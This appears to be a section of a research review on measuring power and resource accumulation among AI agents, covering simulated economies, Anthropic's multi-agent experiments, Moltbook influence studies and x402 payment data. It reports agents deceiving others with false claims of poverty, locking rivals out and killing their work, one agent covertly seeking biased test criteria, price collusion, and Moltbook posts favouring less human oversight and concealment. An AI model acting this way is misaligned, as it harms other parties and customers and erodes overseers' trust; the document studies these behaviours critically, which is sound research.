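Here xᵢ is how much user *i* achieved. The index is 1 if all users do equally well and 1/*n* if one user gets everything, and it equals 1/(*n* × HHI). Opus 5 spread results more evenly than Sonnet 5 and the GPT models. The jobs differ in value, so the best plan isn't perfectly even either. Paliskara and colleagues therefore show that plan's index for comparison, which is better than treating every departure from 1 as unfair. They also leave out runs in which all four users got nothing. The index is undefined for those runs, but they matter for judging how the group did.

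Different instructions removed much of the gap between teams and coordinators. In a simulated clinic where agents compete for appointments, adding three instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. In another environment, agents often placed a group order before receiving a colleague's message. When the software blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when they were rerun unchanged. Such results are better evidence about a particular set-up than about a fixed tendency of the models.

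### An economy that runs for two weeks

These games last for a few rounds or one simulated night. The company Emergence AI built worlds that run for 15 days, with ten agents in each. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five of them. Four each used one model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four models.

Every agent starts with three credits, needs credits to recharge its energy, and dies if its energy reaches zero. Agents earn credits by presenting their achievements to the others, who vote on who deserves a grant, and they can also give credits away or steal them. The rules ban theft, violence, deception and hoarding. The Grok and GPT-5-mini agents all died, so the company calculated Gini coefficients only for the other three worlds.

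| World | Agents alive at the end | Gini of credits | Highest possible Gini | Credits given per agent per day | Confirmed false claims of poverty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 18 |
| Gemini | 10 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 1.40 | 3 |
| Mixed | 3 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 4.44 | 7 |

The mixed world's coefficient of 0.59 is only slightly higher than the others', but it covers just three survivors, and the maximum for three holders is 0.67. If the company used the standard formula, one survivor held about 90% of the survivors' credits. Credits also changed hands fastest in this world, so rapid circulation doesn't imply equal shares. Akkil and colleagues warn that with so few agents, a change in one agent's balance can change the coefficient a lot.

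None of the study's eleven indicators counts hoarding, even though the rules forbid it. The closest evidence is in the last column. Agents told others that they had no credits and would shut down without help, while the ledger showed that they still had some. Akkil and colleagues used a language model to flag possible deception, then checked the flags against the ledger and other records. They could confirm only 12 of the 28 flags in the mixed world, so relying on the language model alone would have more than doubled the count.

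The number of false claims also depends on how long the agents lived. Claude's ten agents made 18 false claims over 15 days, or 0.12 per agent per day. Grok's agents made only four, but they all died within about four days, so their rate was at least 0.10. Gemini's agents lived as long as Claude's and made far fewer false claims, so that difference is harder to attribute to lifespan.

Crime totals are an even weaker measure of accumulation. Emergence AI's web post *Emergence World* reports 683 crimes in Gemini's world, 352 in the mixed world and none in Claude's. The paper counts 237 in the mixed world and doesn't explain the difference. Only 24 of those 237 were thefts. The rest were mostly assaults and arson, which may intimidate others but don't add to anyone's balance.

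Many of the agents had been told to seek an advantage. The resource strategist's role includes using resources to "build loyalty or destabilize rivals", and the intelligence specialist is told to "take what you can". The prompt lists asserting social dominance as a way to restore an agent's influence score, though it adds that violence is a crime. The model still matters. The risk researcher broke rules in 3.6% of its actions in the all-Grok world, but in 0.07% when it ran on Claude in the mixed world. However, those two agents also had different neighbors, and the published figures come from one representative run per world. Emergence AI says it isn't making causal claims about the models.

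### Copies that act alike

Most of these experiments use groups of copies of one model, which affects both how the group behaves and how much we can conclude from its behavior. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) found that instances of one model in similar situations often make the same choice, even when they have many options. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of a shared software project the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying a partner but both lose if both do it, the agents all betrayed each other at the same moment.

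When agents make similar choices, they can leave a resource idle as well as exhaust it. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each had to send a job to one of two services. Service A could complete six jobs and service B two. After all nine learned that A had started working, every agent chose A in all 24 runs of one condition with a Claude Haiku model. Six jobs succeeded in each run, and B went unused. If each agent had chosen at random, with a 75% chance of picking A, about 7.4 jobs would have succeeded on average. The agents had identical prompts and couldn't see each other's choices, so they had little basis for choosing differently.

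The same habit led agents to flood a job queue. Anthropic asked them to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote programs that asked for a place up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,500 requests. A count of requests would suggest an enormous grab for resources, but the group completed almost no jobs. Anthropic's account doesn't give the number each agent got. The instructions didn't call for flooding, but they gave each agent a reason to keep sending requests and no way to agree on a limit.

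### Locking out rivals and raising prices

An agent can also gain control by taking access away from others. For each model, Anthropic did 120 runs of the language-conversion experiment that Anderson described. Each run involved three copies of the model and lasted up to four hours. Agents disabled each other's accounts, removed administrator rights and wrote programs that kept killing their rivals' work. In many runs, one agent won by shutting the others out. This increased its control of the machine but not the three agents' total access.

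Newer models often ended the conflict differently. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs, although some first locked the others out and restored their access later. A score based on the final state would leave out that period of control. In several runs the Mythos 5 agents held a performance contest, and the losers gave up their users' instructions and left the program to the winner. One agent had privately looked for test criteria that seemed neutral but would favor its language. A count of lockouts would leave out these contests, even though the winner ended up with the same control. The agents' methods reveal more about the models than the conflict does, because Anthropic gave them incompatible tasks but didn't tell them to sabotage each other.

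Anthropic's pricing game is the clearest case of a group gaining at outsiders' expense. Three to eight agents sold the same product, paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximize its own profit. In the standard theory of this game, Bertrand competition, sellers keep undercutting one another until the price is close to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still colluded by matching one another's prices to the penny on a public list.

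A shared model may make collusion easier, since each copy can settle on the same price without discussing it. In Vending-Bench Arena, where the sellers ran on different models, one broke the cartel by charging a cent less. But the copies in the prisoner's dilemma all betrayed each other at once, so similarity can also end cooperation. The pricing agents were told to make a profit, and a public price list lets everyone see an undercutter immediately. The result therefore shows that they can collude without talking, but not that they would try to during some other task.

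An analyst can't tell from matching prices alone how much a group has gained, because competing sellers may also charge the same amount. Suppose three sellers pay $10 a unit and customers buy 300 units in total at any price up to $15. If competition pushes the price down to about $10, the sellers make almost no profit. If they all charge $12, they make $600 between them, and their customers pay $600 more. To measure the gain, an analyst has to compare the group's profit with what it would have earned under competition, a figure that Anthropic's account doesn't include.

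## How can influence over other agents be measured?

In Anthropic's pricing game, sellers with no private channel still matched each other's prices to the penny. Suppose one agent lists a product at $12 and two others then do the same. The first agent may have influenced them, but copies of one model often make the same choice independently, so all three might have charged $12 anyway. To tell these cases apart, an analyst has to estimate what the other two would have charged without the first agent's listing.

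Measuring an agent's influence directly requires comparing what happens with and without the agent, or with its message altered. Most studies measure something easier, such as how much attention an agent gets, how often others repeat or act on its messages (uptake), or where it sits in a network of contacts. All of these can be high for an agent that has changed nothing. Empowerment estimates from logs don't provide that comparison either, because they leave out what other agents believe.

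| Measure | What an analyst counts | What else can raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Votes, followers, comments | Spam, automatic replies, prominent placement |
| Uptake | Others who repeat or act on a message | A shared source or a shared model |
| Network position | Links to an agent, often weighted by who makes them | Routine or automatic messages |
| Causal effect | The change in others' behavior when the agent or its message is taken away | Chance differences between runs |

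### Attention, uptake and position

Much of the field evidence comes from Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum where AI agents post in topical communities, comment and vote. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) counted about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from 185,000 active agents between Moltbook's launch in January 2026 and October 6. Weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 during the launch and later fell by more than 90%.

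Votes on Moltbook are a poor guide even to what agents find interesting. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) found that the account with the most karma (a running score meant to reflect votes) had 235,000 points but only four posts. Agents regularly download and follow a checklist from Moltbook. For the first month, the checklist included commenting but not upvoting, and agents commented far more than they voted. One post listed more than 99,000 comments but had only two upvotes, so an analyst would rate its author as very influential if they counted comments and barely influential if they counted upvotes.

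Uptake seems closer to influence because it requires other agents to do something, but an analyst has to check which agents are repeating an idea. *Mind Viruses* (2026) searched Moltbook for ideas that spread from agent to agent and found clusters of posts that at first looked like examples. In each cluster, one or a few accounts had written most of the posts, and new posts stopped soon after those accounts stopped posting. Counting distinct adopters would have avoided mistaking these clusters for spread between agents.

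Even when many different agents adopt the same behavior, they may have copied it from a shared source rather than from each other. For example, Moltbook agents often wrote about "my human", but the platform's instructions suggested the phrase.

A group of agents can also become more alike without any of them changing. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, found that posts in some specialized Moltbook communities grew more similar over time, but long-standing members' language hardly changed. Newcomers already wrote like the community they joined, and agents that fitted in stayed active longer. Sociologists call the tendency to associate with similar others homophily. Shalizi and Thomas proved that observational data generally can't separate it from contagion, in which people or agents change each other.

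PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages, is a common measure of network position. An agent scores highly if it receives comments from other agents that score highly. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) calculated PageRank for each day on Moltbook. Fewer than ten agents stood out on any day, and they were different agents on different days. This is fair evidence that no agent held a lasting central position, but weaker evidence about influence, because many comments were nearly automatic. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that half of all first comments arrived within 55 seconds, and that about 65% of comments did not support, dispute or rephrase the post they answered.

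### Taking the agent away

To measure an agent's causal effect, an analyst first chooses an outcome Y, such as the average price the other sellers charge. The effect of agent *i* is then

effect of *i* = E[Y with *i*] − E[Y without *i*]

E is the average over many runs, which is needed because a language model's output varies from run to run. If the other agents charge $12 on average with the agent present and $10.50 without it, its effect is $1.50. If they charge $12 either way, its effect is zero, even if they seem to follow it closely.

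Removing an agent takes away its work as well as its messages. In the pricing game, it would also leave fewer sellers, which could change prices by itself. A cleaner test would keep the agent in the game and replace only the price it lists.

On a live platform, researchers can measure influence by intervening at random. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Muchnik and others on a site used by people, in which one added upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely. Early votes can therefore affect later ones, which is another reason not to treat a vote total as a record of independent judgments. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026), accounts that appeared to be run by humans or bots gave Reddit users symbolic awards, and the researchers tracked what the recipients did next. The awards encouraged users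 to communicate directly, but Oda and colleagues conclude that people may be resilient to such simple manipulation, though they are less confident that this holds for bots that can hold a conversation.

### Tracing contributions inside a working group

*Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (Venkatesh and Cui, 2026) traced who contributed what in groups of 8 to 512 agents. All the agents in a group had the same model, prompt and tools. They worked on question-answering, coding, reasoning and planning tasks, and the experimenters varied which agents could communicate with each other. In a chain, for example, each agent could communicate only with its neighbors, while in a star all communication went through a hub.

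The study's basic unit is a claim, an intermediate result that one agent produces in one step. Each claim lists the earlier claims it builds on, so an analyst can trace it back to a starting claim. Everything that builds on one starting claim, directly or indirectly, is a cascade. Suppose an agent proposes a database design, a second revises it, two more contradict the revision, and a fifth merges the results. The proposal has led to four events: one revision, two contradictions and one merge.

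Across more than 1.5 million interactions, most cascades were small and a few were enormous. The largest had 1,320 events. Above a minimum size, the probability of a cascade with *x* events followed a truncated power law:

P(x) ∝ x^(−α) e^(−x/x_c)

With the study's estimate of α = 2.22, a cascade of twice the size is about a fifth as common. The exponential term makes the largest cascades even rarer as *x* approaches the cutoff x_c. Venkatesh and Cui attribute the cutoff to limits such as the number of agents and the amount of text a model can handle. This curve fitted better than a log-normal distribution or a power law without a cutoff. Most values of α were between 2 and 3, but they fell as low as 1.82 for contradictions when agents did planning tasks in a mesh, a denser network. Very large events are more common when α is lower.

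Contributions were also unequal. In large groups, the most active 10% of participating agents had a share up to 24 percentage points above an equal one, or about 34% of the total. Venkatesh and Cui explain this by how agents choose what to work on. In their model, the probability that an agent builds on claim *i* is

P(i) = xᵢ^β / Σⱼ xⱼ^β

where xᵢ is the activity the claim has already attracted. If β is 0, all claims are equally likely to be chosen. If β is 1, a claim with ten responses is ten times as likely to get the next one as a claim with a single response. A small early lead can therefore grow, even among identical agents. Conditions with a higher estimated β also had more concentrated contributions (a correlation of 0.97).

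These shares measure activity much better than influence. An agent that revises its own work ten times gets credit for ten claims, while one whose proposal sets the direction for 500 others gets credit for one. Perfect equality is also too strict a benchmark, because some inequality arises by luck. If 100 agents independently produced an average of five claims each, the top ten would typically produce about 18% of them, not 10%.

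An analyst also can't tell from the shares what would happen without the top contributors. Because every agent is a copy of the same model, another might take over the same role and reach the same result. Venkatesh and Cui tested one intervention, which prompted agents to merge their work when a cascade kept branching. It improved the groups' success rate, but it changed how the whole group worked, so it didn't isolate any agent's influence.

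### How a few agents can change a convention

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli came closer to measuring influence in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). They introduced agents with a fixed preference and observed whether the other agents changed.

The experiments use a naming game, usually with 24 agents. The software repeatedly picks two agents at random, and each chooses a letter as a name. If the names match, both gain 100 points, and otherwise both lose 50. An agent sees its last five encounters but isn't told in its prompt that it belongs to a larger group. The groups still settled on a single name, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models.

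Ashery and colleagues tested influence by finding the smallest share of agents that could make a whole group switch from one name to another. They started with groups that had already agreed on one of two names, then introduced agents that always used the other. The share needed was 2%, or about one agent in 48, in one case with Llama-3-70B, and 67% in another with Llama-2-70b. An earlier laboratory experiment with people found that it took about 25%.

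The threshold also depended on which name the group was already using. Groups that started with no history tended to adopt one of the two names more often, and that name was harder to displace. In Llama-3.1-70B groups, the weaker name was so unstable that agents abandoned it even without committed agents. Someone who added a few committed agents and saw the group switch would have wrongly credited them with the change, unless they compared it with a run that had none.

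Even a well-controlled removal test can give odd results for individual agents. Suppose a switch requires six committed agents. If there are exactly six, removing any one prevents the switch, so each appears to be responsible for all of it. If there are seven, removing any one makes no difference, so each appears to have no influence, although the seven together changed the whole group. Empowerment had the same problem in the example of the two doors that open with one key or two. An analyst therefore has to test removing sets of agents as well as single ones.

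The experiment is strong evidence that a few agents can change an arbitrary convention, at least among these older models, but much weaker evidence that they could persuade others to hand over a password or change suppliers. The agents earned points for agreeing and had no other reason to prefer one letter to another, whereas a real request might conflict with an agent's task.

### The Propensity Labs analysis

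PropensityLabs' *Power Seeking Agents Are Winning on MoltBook*, from early 2026, examined whether power-seeking agents had disproportionate influence on a real platform. PropensityLabs had a Gemini model judge Moltbook's 1,000 most upvoted posts, and the model flagged 93 as power-seeking. It classed 55 of these as "governance capture", meaning proposals to change Moltbook's rules or structure in ways that give agents more authority. Another 16 sought resources such as moderator rights, 8 sought less human oversight, 7 concerned self-preservation and 7 concerned concealment from people.

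The 93 posts came from 65 authors. According to PropensityLabs, these were 0.52% of all authors but had received 64.3% of all upvotes on the platform. This is not strong evidence that power-seeking earns upvotes, because PropensityLabs had chosen the posts by their upvotes, and any authors picked from that list would tend to hold a large share. If the model had flagged posts about the weather, their authors might have had a similar share. Upvotes on Moltbook were also very concentrated overall, with the top 1% of agents holding 43.5% of them in Zerhoudi and colleagues' larger dataset.

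PropensityLabs also gives a fairer comparison, in which flagged posts had about 1.5 times as many upvotes as unflagged ones, and their authors had about twice the karma and 1.6 times the followers of unflagged agents. The 65 authors averaged more than 300 times as many upvotes as everyone else on the platform, so the twofold gap in karma is presumably with other authors in the top 1,000. Nearly all of their apparent dominance disappears when they are compared with other successful authors.

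The same figures suggest that the flagged posts' authors received most of the 64.3% for other posts. If the 1.5 is a ratio of averages within the sample, the 93 flagged posts received about 13% of the sample's upvotes, and therefore at most 13% of the platform's.

One account, Senator_Tommy, wrote 23% of the flagged posts, or about 21. The other 64 authors wrote roughly 72, little more than one each. A difference between flagged and unflagged posts could therefore partly reflect that account's popularity. Repeating the comparison without it would be an easy check.

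Even the fairer comparison covers only posts that succeeded. If most power-seeking posts on Moltbook got no votes, a list of the top 1,000 wouldn't show it. A better study would check a random sample of posts for power-seeking and compare flagged posts with unflagged ones of similar age, in the same community and by authors with similar followings. This would measure attention reasonably well, but not influence, because a popular proposal to reform Moltbook doesn't give agents any authority unless someone carries it out.

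In one test closer to measuring influence, PropensityLabs checked whether agents exposed to power-seeking behavior tended to imitate it. So far, it has found that they don't. This result deserves more weight than the 64% figure.

### How much of the activity did people direct?

Some apparent influence among Moltbook's agents may come from people. De Marzo and colleagues cite an investigation by the security firm Wiz, which found that about 17,000 people controlled the platform's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each.

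Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to identify human direction from the timing of posts. OpenClaw, the software behind Moltbook's agents, wakes an agent on a schedule, so an agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals. A person who tells it to post at other times breaks the pattern. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of an agent's intervals between posts divided by their average. Agents below 0.5 were classed as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were classed as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced, and the rest as unclear. The other 82% of accounts had posted too little to classify.

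These percentages are shaky because Li had no agents of known status to check them against. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 busiest persistent agents acted at irregular intervals, though they often acted less than a minute apart and were almost certainly automated. They also report that Moltbook changed its suggested check-in from every few hours to every 30 minutes on February 5, in the middle of Li's two-week observation period. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for eight days and then exactly every half hour for five would have a coefficient of about 1.2, so Li's method would class it as human-influenced even if no human had intervened.

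A regular schedule doesn't rule out human direction either. An operator can write standing instructions that set an agent's opinions and topics, and the agent can follow them on schedule for weeks. *When Agents Talk* (2026) therefore describes Moltbook agents as closer to programmable personas than to independent actors. Senator_Tommy posted about a coalition free of human oversight, but the posts alone aren't enough to determine whether the idea came from a model's own tendencies or from a line its operator wrote.

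### Did posts change other agents?

Li, Li and Zhou carried out the most direct test on Moltbook. Whenever an agent commented on a post, they checked whether the agent's own posts became more similar to that post afterwards, as they should have if it had influenced the agent. In their example, they compared up to 20 of the agent's posts from before the comment with up to 20 from after it. They ran the same comparison with random posts from the same day, since a popular topic could make everyone's writing more alike. The average change in similarity was about zero, and it was much the same for the random posts.

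The study also tested whether agents moved toward the kinds of posts that had earned them votes. For each batch of posts, it measured whether the next batch was closer to the most upvoted posts than to the least upvoted. Shuffling the votes made almost no difference to the result, so agents didn't seem to be learning from the votes.

The average could be zero even if a few agents changed a lot. The comparison also mainly covers prolific agents, whose writing Li, Li and Zhou found to be the most stable. And measuring text similarity would miss an agent that read a post, wrote as usual and then installed a malicious program.

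*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) concluded instead that upvotes increase an agent's activity. It calculated the share of each agent's posts that came after its most upvoted one and treated a share above one half as a sign of this effect. But an agent that posts once a day for 30 days, with its most popular post on day 5, would have a share of 25/30, or 83%, even though its posting rate never changed. Early posts probably had an advantage in attracting upvotes, because the proportion of Moltbook posts that received any comment fell from 90% to 32% after the February 5 change. *MoltNet*'s result is therefore weak evidence against the finding that votes have no effect.

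Feng and colleagues also found that conflict early in a thread made later conflict more likely. But a divisive topic could cause both, and *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) cautions that reply links on Moltbook show association, not cause.

The clearest changes in behavior followed edits to the platform's instructions. Around March 1, Moltbook rewrote the checklist, a file that the platform's owner controls, to tell agents not to post just because some time had passed. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that daily posts fell by 48%, from about 33,900 to 17,600. They had only four days of data after the change and no group of agents that kept the old checklist, so some of the drop may have had other causes. But the drop is far larger than any effect researchers have found of one Moltbook agent's posts on another agent.

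## How much money do AI agents hold and move, and how could one tell?

Money is easier to track than influence, because every payment has an amount, a sender and a receiver. Some AI agents pay over public blockchains, which are shared ledgers anyone can read, so researchers can count these payments without asking a company for data. But the ledgers don't show who owns each account, or whether an agent, an ordinary script or a person made a payment, so estimates of how much genuine trade the same set of payments contains can differ by a factor of more than 100.

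### How an agent pays through x402

The most widely used protocol for agents' payments is x402. Its name comes from code 402, "Payment Required", a long-dormant part of the standard that programs use to request things from web servers. Suppose an agent wants to use a web-scraping service that charges one cent per query:

1. The agent sends its request to the seller's server.
2. The server answers with code 402, the price and the address to pay.
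3. The agent signs an authorization to move one cent out of its wallet, a blockchain account that works with a secret key. The money is usually USDC, a digital token designed to be worth one dollar.
4. The agent repeats its request and attaches the authorization.
5. A go-between called a facilitator checks the authorization, submits it to the blockchain and pays the network fee, known as gas.
6. The server delivers the result.

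Card fees are too high for payments this small. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that Stripe's standard U.S. rate for online card payments is 2.9% plus $0.30, so the fee would be 30 times the price of the query.

Each settlement (completed payment) leaves a public record of the amount and the addresses of the payer, the recipient and the relayer, which is the facilitator's account that submitted the transaction. The record doesn't identify the operator. One operator may control hundreds of payers, and may control the recipient too.

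### Finding the payments

Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, studied x402 on Base, a blockchain developed by the crypto exchange Coinbase, from September 17, 2025 to June 23, 2026. Their first problem was that nothing on the blockchain marks a payment as x402. Base logs an event whenever someone uses a signed authorization to move USDC, but software that doesn't use x402 also makes this kind of transfer. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of registered agents, therefore treats a count of these events as an upper limit on the number of x402 payments.

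Ling and colleagues found 140.3 million such events, worth $772 million. Counting everything sent by any address that had ever relayed one would have given a far less accurate total of $42.3 billion, because the same addresses also handle large transfers unrelated to x402. The study counted only transfers that logged the event and came from one of 129 relayer addresses belonging to 30 known facilitators. This left 136.7 million settlements worth $44.1 million, or 32 cents each on average.

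A few addresses accounted for almost all of this activity. The Gini coefficient was above 0.98 for settlements per payer, settlements per recipient and value per payer. These coefficients are based on payments and don't measure how unequally balances were spread across wallets.

As in the earlier example of 400 linked agents, concentration also depends on who counts as one participant. It took the 112 busiest payer wallets to make up more than half of all settlements, but only three operators once Ling and colleagues had grouped the wallets. The relayers also looked competitive when each address was counted separately, with an HHI of 292. Grouping the addresses by facilitator raises the HHI to about 4,400, largely because Coinbase ran 40 of the 129 addresses and handled 63.5% of settlements.

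### When honest customers are also bots

Crypto market investigators look for signs of wash trading, in which someone trades with themselves to make a market look busy. These signs include trades at machine-like intervals, identical or round amounts, and many accounts funded from the same source.

Ling and colleagues explain why these signs fail here. An honest AI agent is a program, so it may well pay at regular intervals. It pays the same tiny amount each time if the seller charges a fixed price per query. A company that provides wallets for its customers' agents will often fill them from one account.

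The test that still works is whether the money reaches anyone other than the funder. Suppose a company puts $50 into each of 100 agents' wallets. If the agents buy data from outside sellers, the money leaves the company's control. But if they all pay one address that sends the money back to the company, the ledger shows no purchase from anyone else, however many payments there were. The return transfer is suspicious because a facilitator only passes a payment on to the seller, and an ordinary sale gives the seller no reason to send its receipts to whoever funded the buyer.

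To apply this test, Ling and colleagues traced the settlements, the funding of wallets, and the transfers out of busy recipients. They grouped wallets into a cluster if they shared a dedicated funder or had addresses with an improbably similar pattern. Exchanges and similar services didn't count as dedicated funders, because they send money to thousands of unrelated people. They then sorted every settlement into one of three tiers.

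| Tier | What the ledger shows | Share of settlements | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet pays itself, or no money ever leaves the cluster | 21.2% | $23.9 million |
| Internal | Payer and recipient are in one cluster, but some money leaves it | 63.8% | $7.4 million |
| Unattributed | The recipient is outside the payer's cluster, or the payer has no known cluster | 15.0% | $12.8 million |

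Almost all the fictitious settlements were payments from a wallet to itself. Three wallets made 27.1 million such payments in November 2025, then all stopped within the same two seconds. In the largest internal cluster, lnpay, 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to one hub and none to an outside seller. The hub took in $415,765 and sent 98.3% of it back to the wallets' funder. The funder had put in $10,000, so the same money probably circulated dozens of times.

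Payments classed as "internal" may still be genuine. If a company provides wallets to thousands of real customers and also sells them data, their purchases could look like payments within one cluster. Ling and colleagues say they don't claim that each cluster has a single owner, and they compare internal settlements to entries in a payment processor's own books. But at one point they describe the first two tiers together, 85% of the total, as operators paying their own addresses, which goes further than their evidence. When they gave the benefit of the doubt to every cluster linked only by a shared funder, the figure fell to 72%.

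### How much of the trade was genuine?

Ling and colleagues put the independent economy at between $187,861 and $20.3 million over 280 days, or about $670 to $72,000 a day. The upper figure includes all the money that isn't fictitious, while the lower includes only the unattributed money that went to sellers in Coinbase's public catalog of x402 services.

The lower figure isn't a minimum, because a seller in the catalog might secretly control some of its customers. As the study acknowledges, finding no link between two wallets doesn't prove there isn't one. The lower figure also leaves out any honest seller that isn't in the catalog. The higher figure is more reliable, since a wallet that pays itself hasn't bought anything from someone else.

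Few of the catalog's sellers can have accumulated much from their sales. Its 25,163 listings on Base led to only 811 payment addresses, of which 624 had received at least one payment. The median lifetime revenue of those 624 was $3.96, and 249 had earned $10 or more.

Faking settlements was cheap. Ling and colleagues estimate that all 136.7 million settlements cost about $356,000 in gas, or a quarter of a cent each, and the facilitators paid it. Public rankings of x402 services by number of payments gave operators a reason to inflate their counts. When the largest facilitator began charging for each settlement on January 1, 2026, daily settlements fell by about 684,000. This suggests much of the activity depended on settlements being free, but several large operators were winding down within days of the change, so the fee may not explain the whole drop.

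The study also found that most wallets paying services in the catalog had a strong daily rhythm, while those in the fictitious and internal tiers paid almost evenly around the clock. This supports the grouping, but timing would be a poor test of whether an agent is genuine. A daily rhythm suggests that people are starting the tasks, and an agent that worked on its own all night would look more like the wallets in the fictitious and internal tiers.

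### Registered agents

Another way to estimate the size of an agent economy is to count registered agents. EIP-8004, also written ERC-8004, is a standard for public registries of agents on blockchains. A registration gives an agent an identity and links it to an address, a description of what the agent offers and feedback from others. Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 identities on 26 blockchains on August 3, 2026.

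The number of identities isn't the number of working agents. BNB Smart Chain had 62% of the identities but only 2% of the feedback, or about one feedback entry for every 20 identities, compared with about ten entries per identity on Base. Identities also don't each have their own wallet. Jin and colleagues sampled 746 identities that advertised tools for other agents to use, and traced them to only 605 wallets. Of these, 445 had sent at least one transaction since January. The study recorded what those wallets did, such as moving or exchanging tokens, but not how much they held.

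Jin and colleagues also counted x402 payments on Base over the 30 days to early August. They found 11.6 million settlements worth $639,049, an average of 5.5 cents each, from 16,892 buyers to 84,314 sellers. They conclude that x402 has become an active market with many sellers.

It would be wrong to take those sellers as independent businesses, because the study doesn't remove self-payments or group wallets into clusters.

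Ling and colleagues' data had about four payers for every recipient, whereas here there were five recipients for every payer. The reversal could come from a real change in the market or from one operator paying thousands of its own addresses.

### Why the totals differ

In *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge (2026), a researcher at the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs, found $52.7 million in x402 payments on three blockchains since May 2025. After Hodge removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, $25.6 million of likely commerce remained.

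Hodge then estimated how much of that came from agents, using two tests. The looser one counted any payer whose payments varied in size and averaged less than a dollar. The stricter one also required activity over several months, and either a registration or payments to more than one seller. Agents accounted for 7.5% of the money under the looser test, or roughly $1.9 million, and 0.6% under the stricter one, or roughly $150,000. Hodge acknowledges that the tests would classify an agent as a script if it bought the same thing at the same price every day. The screens for commerce can instead let too much through. A cluster like lnpay, in which 337 wallets pay one hub, would pass all three.

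Levine's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* compares three figures for payments through one protocol over the same 30 days. Bloomberg reported $24 million, citing the protocol's own website. Data from the analytics firm Allium showed about $3 million on the blockchain, and an analyst at Artemis, another data firm, reduced this to $1.6 million by filtering out wash trading.

| Count | Period | Blockchains | Before filtering | After filtering |
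|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | 280 days to June 2026 | Base | $44.1 million | $0.19–20.3 million |
| Jin and colleagues | 30 days to August 2026 | Base | $0.64 million | No filter for fake trade |
| Hodge | May 2025 to September 2026 | Base, Solana, Polygon | $52.7 million | $25.6 million |
| Levine | 30 days | Not specified | $3 million | $1.6 million |

The totals differ mostly because of what each analyst removes. The unfiltered totals are closer. Ling and colleagues also found $9.0 million on Solana, using a looser rule, which together with their figure for Base makes about $53 million. That is very close to Hodge's total, although the periods and lists of facilitators differ.

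The two estimates also cover different periods. Ling and colleagues' total averages $4.7 million per 30 days, about seven times what Jin and colleagues found for a later month. Removing the fictitious tier lowers that average to $2.2 million, still more than three times the later figure. The rest of the gap could reflect a real decline or Jin and colleagues' shorter list of facilitators.

The filters also test different things. Ling and colleagues check whether a payment reached an independent party, and Hodge checks whether an agent made it. A payment can pass only the first test if a person's script buys data from an independent seller, or only the second if an agent pays its own operator. Neither filter measures how much money an agent kept.

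The companies have commercial interests in this subject, though that doesn't make their numbers wrong. Hodge's article ends with a call for better monitoring of agents' payments, which is close to what TRM Labs sells. Levine is a partner at the crypto investor a16z crypto. His low figure doesn't make the industry look good, but he uses it to argue that large companies are building for much greater demand later.

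### What agents hold

Payment totals are a poor measure of how much money an agent holds, because an agent can pass on what it receives. The lnpay hub, for example, took in $415,765 but kept almost nothing.

Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026), in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, come closer to measuring holdings. They examined crypto projects that present themselves as AI investment agents and studied ten in more detail. Of those, five had public figures for the assets they managed on November 30, 2025.

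| Project | Assets managed |
|---|---|
| Giza | $6,888,486 |
| ai16z / Eliza | $138,957 |
| Alpha Arena | $42,400 |
| Truth Terminal | $17,485 |
| AIXBT | $3,393 |

Giza had 97% of the money, spread over 30,000 agents with about $230 each, but it was in individual users' wallets. If the users can withdraw it whenever they like, the total is a better measure of how much people trust Giza than of what its agents own. An analyst would have to find out who can move the money, and under what conditions, before treating it as one holding.

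Token prices can be as misleading as payment counts. Many of these projects issue their own tokens, whose combined value once exceeded $3 billion. For some, the token's market value was more than 10,000 times the assets the agent managed. At that ratio, an agent with a $30 million token would manage $3,000.

Yu and colleagues also analyzed 11 agent treasuries on Solana. These had more than $30 million in paper gains, while people who held the agents' tokens had lost $191.7 million overall. Paper gains are calculated at current prices, but a treasury that sold a large amount of a thinly traded token would probably push the token's price down. A cautious estimate would therefore use the amount the treasuries could get by selling their holdings. All three researchers work for crypto firms, though their findings don't favor these products.

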